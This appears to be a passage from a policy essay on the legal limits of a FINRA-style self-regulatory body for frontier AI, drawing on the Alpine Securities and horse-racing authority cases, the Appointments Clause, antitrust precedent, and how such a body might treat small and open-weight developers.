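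FINRA has much more power than the coal boards, since it can put a broker out of business. One of its panels found that the brokerage Alpine Securities had charged customers unreasonable fees, and ordered Alpine to stop. Alpine appealed within FINRA and also sued, arguing that FINRA's structure was unconstitutional. FINRA's enforcement staff then accused Alpine of violating the order and tried to expel it through an expedited proceeding. The expulsion would have taken effect immediately, before the SEC could review it.

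A district court refused to intervene in FINRA's proceeding against Alpine, partly because the SEC can review all of FINRA's decisions, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals Partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* (2024). In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, partly reversed that decision. It held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC reviewed the case, because an expelled firm might not survive long enough to benefit from a later win. But it let the proceeding continue, and Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) notes that it did not reach Alpine's main constitutional challenges. The Supreme Court later declined to hear Alpine's appeal, according to AltsWire's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Alpine's Challenge to FINRA's Authority*.

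This ruling has little effect on FINRA, which expelled only one firm in 2025, but it could matter much more for AI. If every model had to pass the private body's tests before release, a failed test would keep a company's product off the market, much as expulsion keeps a broker out of business. Courts might therefore require a government agency to confirm a failure before it takes effect. That delay would be tolerable for an unreleased model, but the agency would need its own power to immediately suspend a dangerous model already in use while it reviewed the case.

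### What the horse-racing cases add

In 2020 Congress let a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under FTC oversight. Congress borrowed the design from FINRA but did not give the FTC the SEC's power to rewrite rules. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the authority's policy choices. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could neither question those choices nor rewrite the rules. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to change the rules, and every appeals court that has considered the amended rulemaking system has upheld it.

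The courts still disagree about enforcement. The Supreme Court sent the cases back for reconsideration in June 2025. That December the Sixth Circuit unanimously upheld the law again, calling the racing authority "subordinate to" the FTC (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025)). The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in June 2026. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, wrote that the authority could investigate, search, fine and sue people without asking the FTC, and that review afterward came too late.

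Duncan gives the example of a veterinarian who left two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer. The authority's investigators searched the trailer, and the veterinarian received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. The FTC declined to review the case. Sauer and colleagues respond by citing the rule that limits how often a jockey may strike a horse. If the authority penalizes a jockey after watching a video of the race, they argue, the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so the authority's penalty is in effect only a recommendation.

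Both examples have counterparts in AI. A government agency could rerun a failed test on a saved copy of the model, just as the FTC can rewatch the race. But it could not undo an inspection after private examiners had read a company's secret files. The Fifth Circuit's objection therefore applies more to audits than to tests, although audits are how the private body would check whether a company was keeping its promises.

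An AI body modeled closely on FINRA should do better in court than the racing authority. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) notes that the Fifth Circuit distinguished the two because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel its registration and remove its directors. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on the racing authority on hold, and the government has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. By early December the Court had apparently not said whether it would.

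### Who appoints the people in charge

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional, so Congress can't copy it for AI. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free enterprise and limited government. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers, and the Senate must confirm the most senior. Morgan says FINRA's leaders do the work of federal officers without being appointed this way. More supervision would not answer this objection. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, makes the same argument about the racing authority.

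The courts have not accepted this so far. Even the Fifth Circuit held that the racing authority's directors are not federal officers, because under Supreme Court precedent the authority is a private body. But another petition now asks the Supreme Court to reconsider. Supreme Court Report, a website that analyzes the Court's docket, gives the petition a 28 percent chance of a hearing, compared with about 4 percent for an average case.

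If Morgan is right, Thomas's plan would lose one of the main benefits of an SRO, a board the president can't dismiss. Congress could let the supervising agency appoint the board, as the SEC appoints the PCAOB's, but the SEC replaced nearly all of the PCAOB's members after a change of administration. Thomas's plan may also invite the challenge, since one of its options is for Congress to name the first independent directors in the law.

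### More power to punish means more government

The Cato Institute analysis of FINRA argues that supervision by a government agency, which is meant to make a private regulator lawful, undermines the reason for having one. If the agency supervises loosely, the private body exercises public power without answering to the public. Close supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that the private body was supposed to avoid. FINRA's history since the 1975 reforms fits this pattern, and Cato expects an AI body to follow it.

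The level of control that courts are likely to require depends on what the private body does.

| What the private body does | Government control it probably needs |
|---|---|
| Publishes test methods or gives advice | Little or none |
| Writes binding rules | An agency that approves the rules and can rewrite them |
| Searches, investigates and fines | Disputed: later review is enough for the Sixth Circuit but not for the Fifth |
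| Expels a company or blocks its product | Agency review before the decision takes effect |

Thomas designed the supervisor's powers with these limits in mind. Besides approving rules and hearing appeals, the supervisor could enforce the rules directly, because Thomas thinks leaving enforcement entirely to the SRO would be legally risky. To stop a political supervisor from taking over the rulebook, Thomas would let it edit rules only on subjects the SRO covers and require it to give reasons that a court could review.

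This might still not satisfy the Fifth Circuit, because the SRO could open investigations and impose lighter penalties on its own. Congress could require the supervisor to approve each investigation and penalty in advance. That would be impractical in horse racing, where the authority has issued more than 3,300 rulings, but perhaps manageable with a dozen AI companies.

Cato's objection is strongest on speed, since each approval takes time. It is weaker on expertise and pay, because an SRO could still use industry money to pay its engineers well even if a public official had to sign its most serious decisions. The risk is that the official would approve every decision without scrutiny, which would formally satisfy the law but give the public little protection.

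Cato would instead divide the work among private bodies that specialize in particular dangers, each under an agency that knows the field, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological risks. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. Only government could suspend a model or exclude a company, unless an agency promptly reviewed a private body's decision to do so before it took effect. This arrangement would probably be easier to defend in court. But one frontier model can be dangerous in several ways, so a developer might face conflicting demands from several bodies. It is also unclear which existing agency would supervise the body responsible for the risk of losing control of a model.

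Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas takes a position between Thomas and Morgan. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, he sees "a serious argument" for giving private experts substantial authority, partly because other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than the US government. But he calls the argument incomplete because its supporters may underestimate both the constitutional barriers and the past failures of audited self-regulation.

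### When rivals agree to be careful

American antitrust law bans agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. If three AI companies agreed to delay releasing their next models by two months, customers would wait longer for better products and the companies would lose no business to one another. That could look like a cartel restricting supply, even if the companies were honestly worried about biological weapons.

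A safety motive is a poor defense for an agreement among competitors to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned its engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this argument because, under antitrust law, competitors can't decide that competition itself is too dangerous. An AI company makes a similar argument when it says a race would make everyone cut corners on safety.

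Companies have more freedom to agree on how to test a model or report an incident, because each can still decide when to release its product. The agreements that would slow a race the most, such as the joint slowdown Hassabis suggests, therefore carry the greatest legal risk. *Governing AI Without Agencies* calls antitrust the main legal limit on private governance, and recommends open procedures, fair treatment of members and careful limits on the information rivals share.

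The exemption that Thomas wants from Congress would remove this risk, but it can also protect agreements that have nothing to do with safety. Members of the New York Stock Exchange fixed their commissions for most of its history, and in 1975 the Supreme Court held that investors could not sue over the fixed commissions under antitrust law, because Congress had left the matter to the SEC. An exemption for AI should cover tests, incident reports and delays that the supervisor has approved, and explicitly exclude agreements about prices, wages and customers.

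### Small companies and open models

Large companies can also use a safety standard to keep competitors out. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in buildings. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to such conduct. If Congress exempted an AI standards body from antitrust law too broadly, a small developer might not be able to bring a similar case.

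Even a fair rule can cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $1 million audit is 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion, but 5 percent for one with $20 million. Thomas replies that only companies that train enormous models would have to join, and that membership would cost little compared with computing power. This is convincing for now, but will be less so if the threshold comes to depend on capability and training becomes cheap enough for a small company to reach it.

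Existing SROs provide some evidence that self-regulation favours large firms, but it is thin. The clearest case is probably the NASD, which the SEC found in 1996 had pursued small trading firms while sparing large dealers. Its successor, FINRA, now reserves three board seats for small firms. FINRA's membership has still fallen from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,200, but mergers and a shift toward investment advice could explain much of the decline.

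The National HBPA, which represents racehorse owners and trainers, complains of control by "a small number of industry elite" (*5th Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down HISA for Third Time*). The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents some horsemen in court, says the costs and penalties could force less wealthy people out of the sport. Neither group is neutral, and five of the racing authority's nine board members come from outside the industry.

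The dispute over the racing authority's fees is more informative. The authority at first charged more where prize money was higher. The racetrack company Churchill Downs, billed about $2 million, sued and won in April 2026, and the authority now charges by the number of starts. Suppose two tracks each have 1,000 starts, but one pays out $10 million in prizes and the other $1 million. If the authority needs $110,000, the tracks would pay $100,000 and $10,000 under a fee based only on prizes, but $55,000 each under a fee per start. An AI body that charged per model instead of by revenue or computing power would similarly shift costs toward small developers.

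Open-weight developers can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so a rule that every developer must be able to shut down its model would in effect ban open weights. Companies that sell closed models would gain from the ban, though they might also be right that open weights are dangerous, since users can strip the safeguards from an open model. The fairest test of such a rule is probably whether the body would apply the same limit on risk to both kinds of model.

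Thomas would have the public supervisor, not the SRO, set the rules for open-weight models and pay for testing those models. This would keep closed-model companies from writing their competitors' rules and spare small deployers much of the cost. The proposal for elected industry seats is less helpful to small members, because the largest companies might win every seat. Reserving a seat for small developers, as FINRA does for small brokers, would be safer.

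### Why Europe has less of this problem

European law also limits delegation. In 1958 the European Court of Justice ruled that the authority in charge of coal and steel could not hand broad discretionary powers to private bodies. The GDPR stays well within that limit because it provides for monitors in law and leaves nearly all the power to punish with public authorities.

The GDPR also directs those who draft codes to consider the needs of small firms, and a firm that finds a code too expensive can stay out and comply with the law in another way. An AI company could do the same with the EU's AI Code. An American SRO with mandatory membership would not allow this, so a small developer that disliked its rules would have to persuade the supervisor to change them or go to court.
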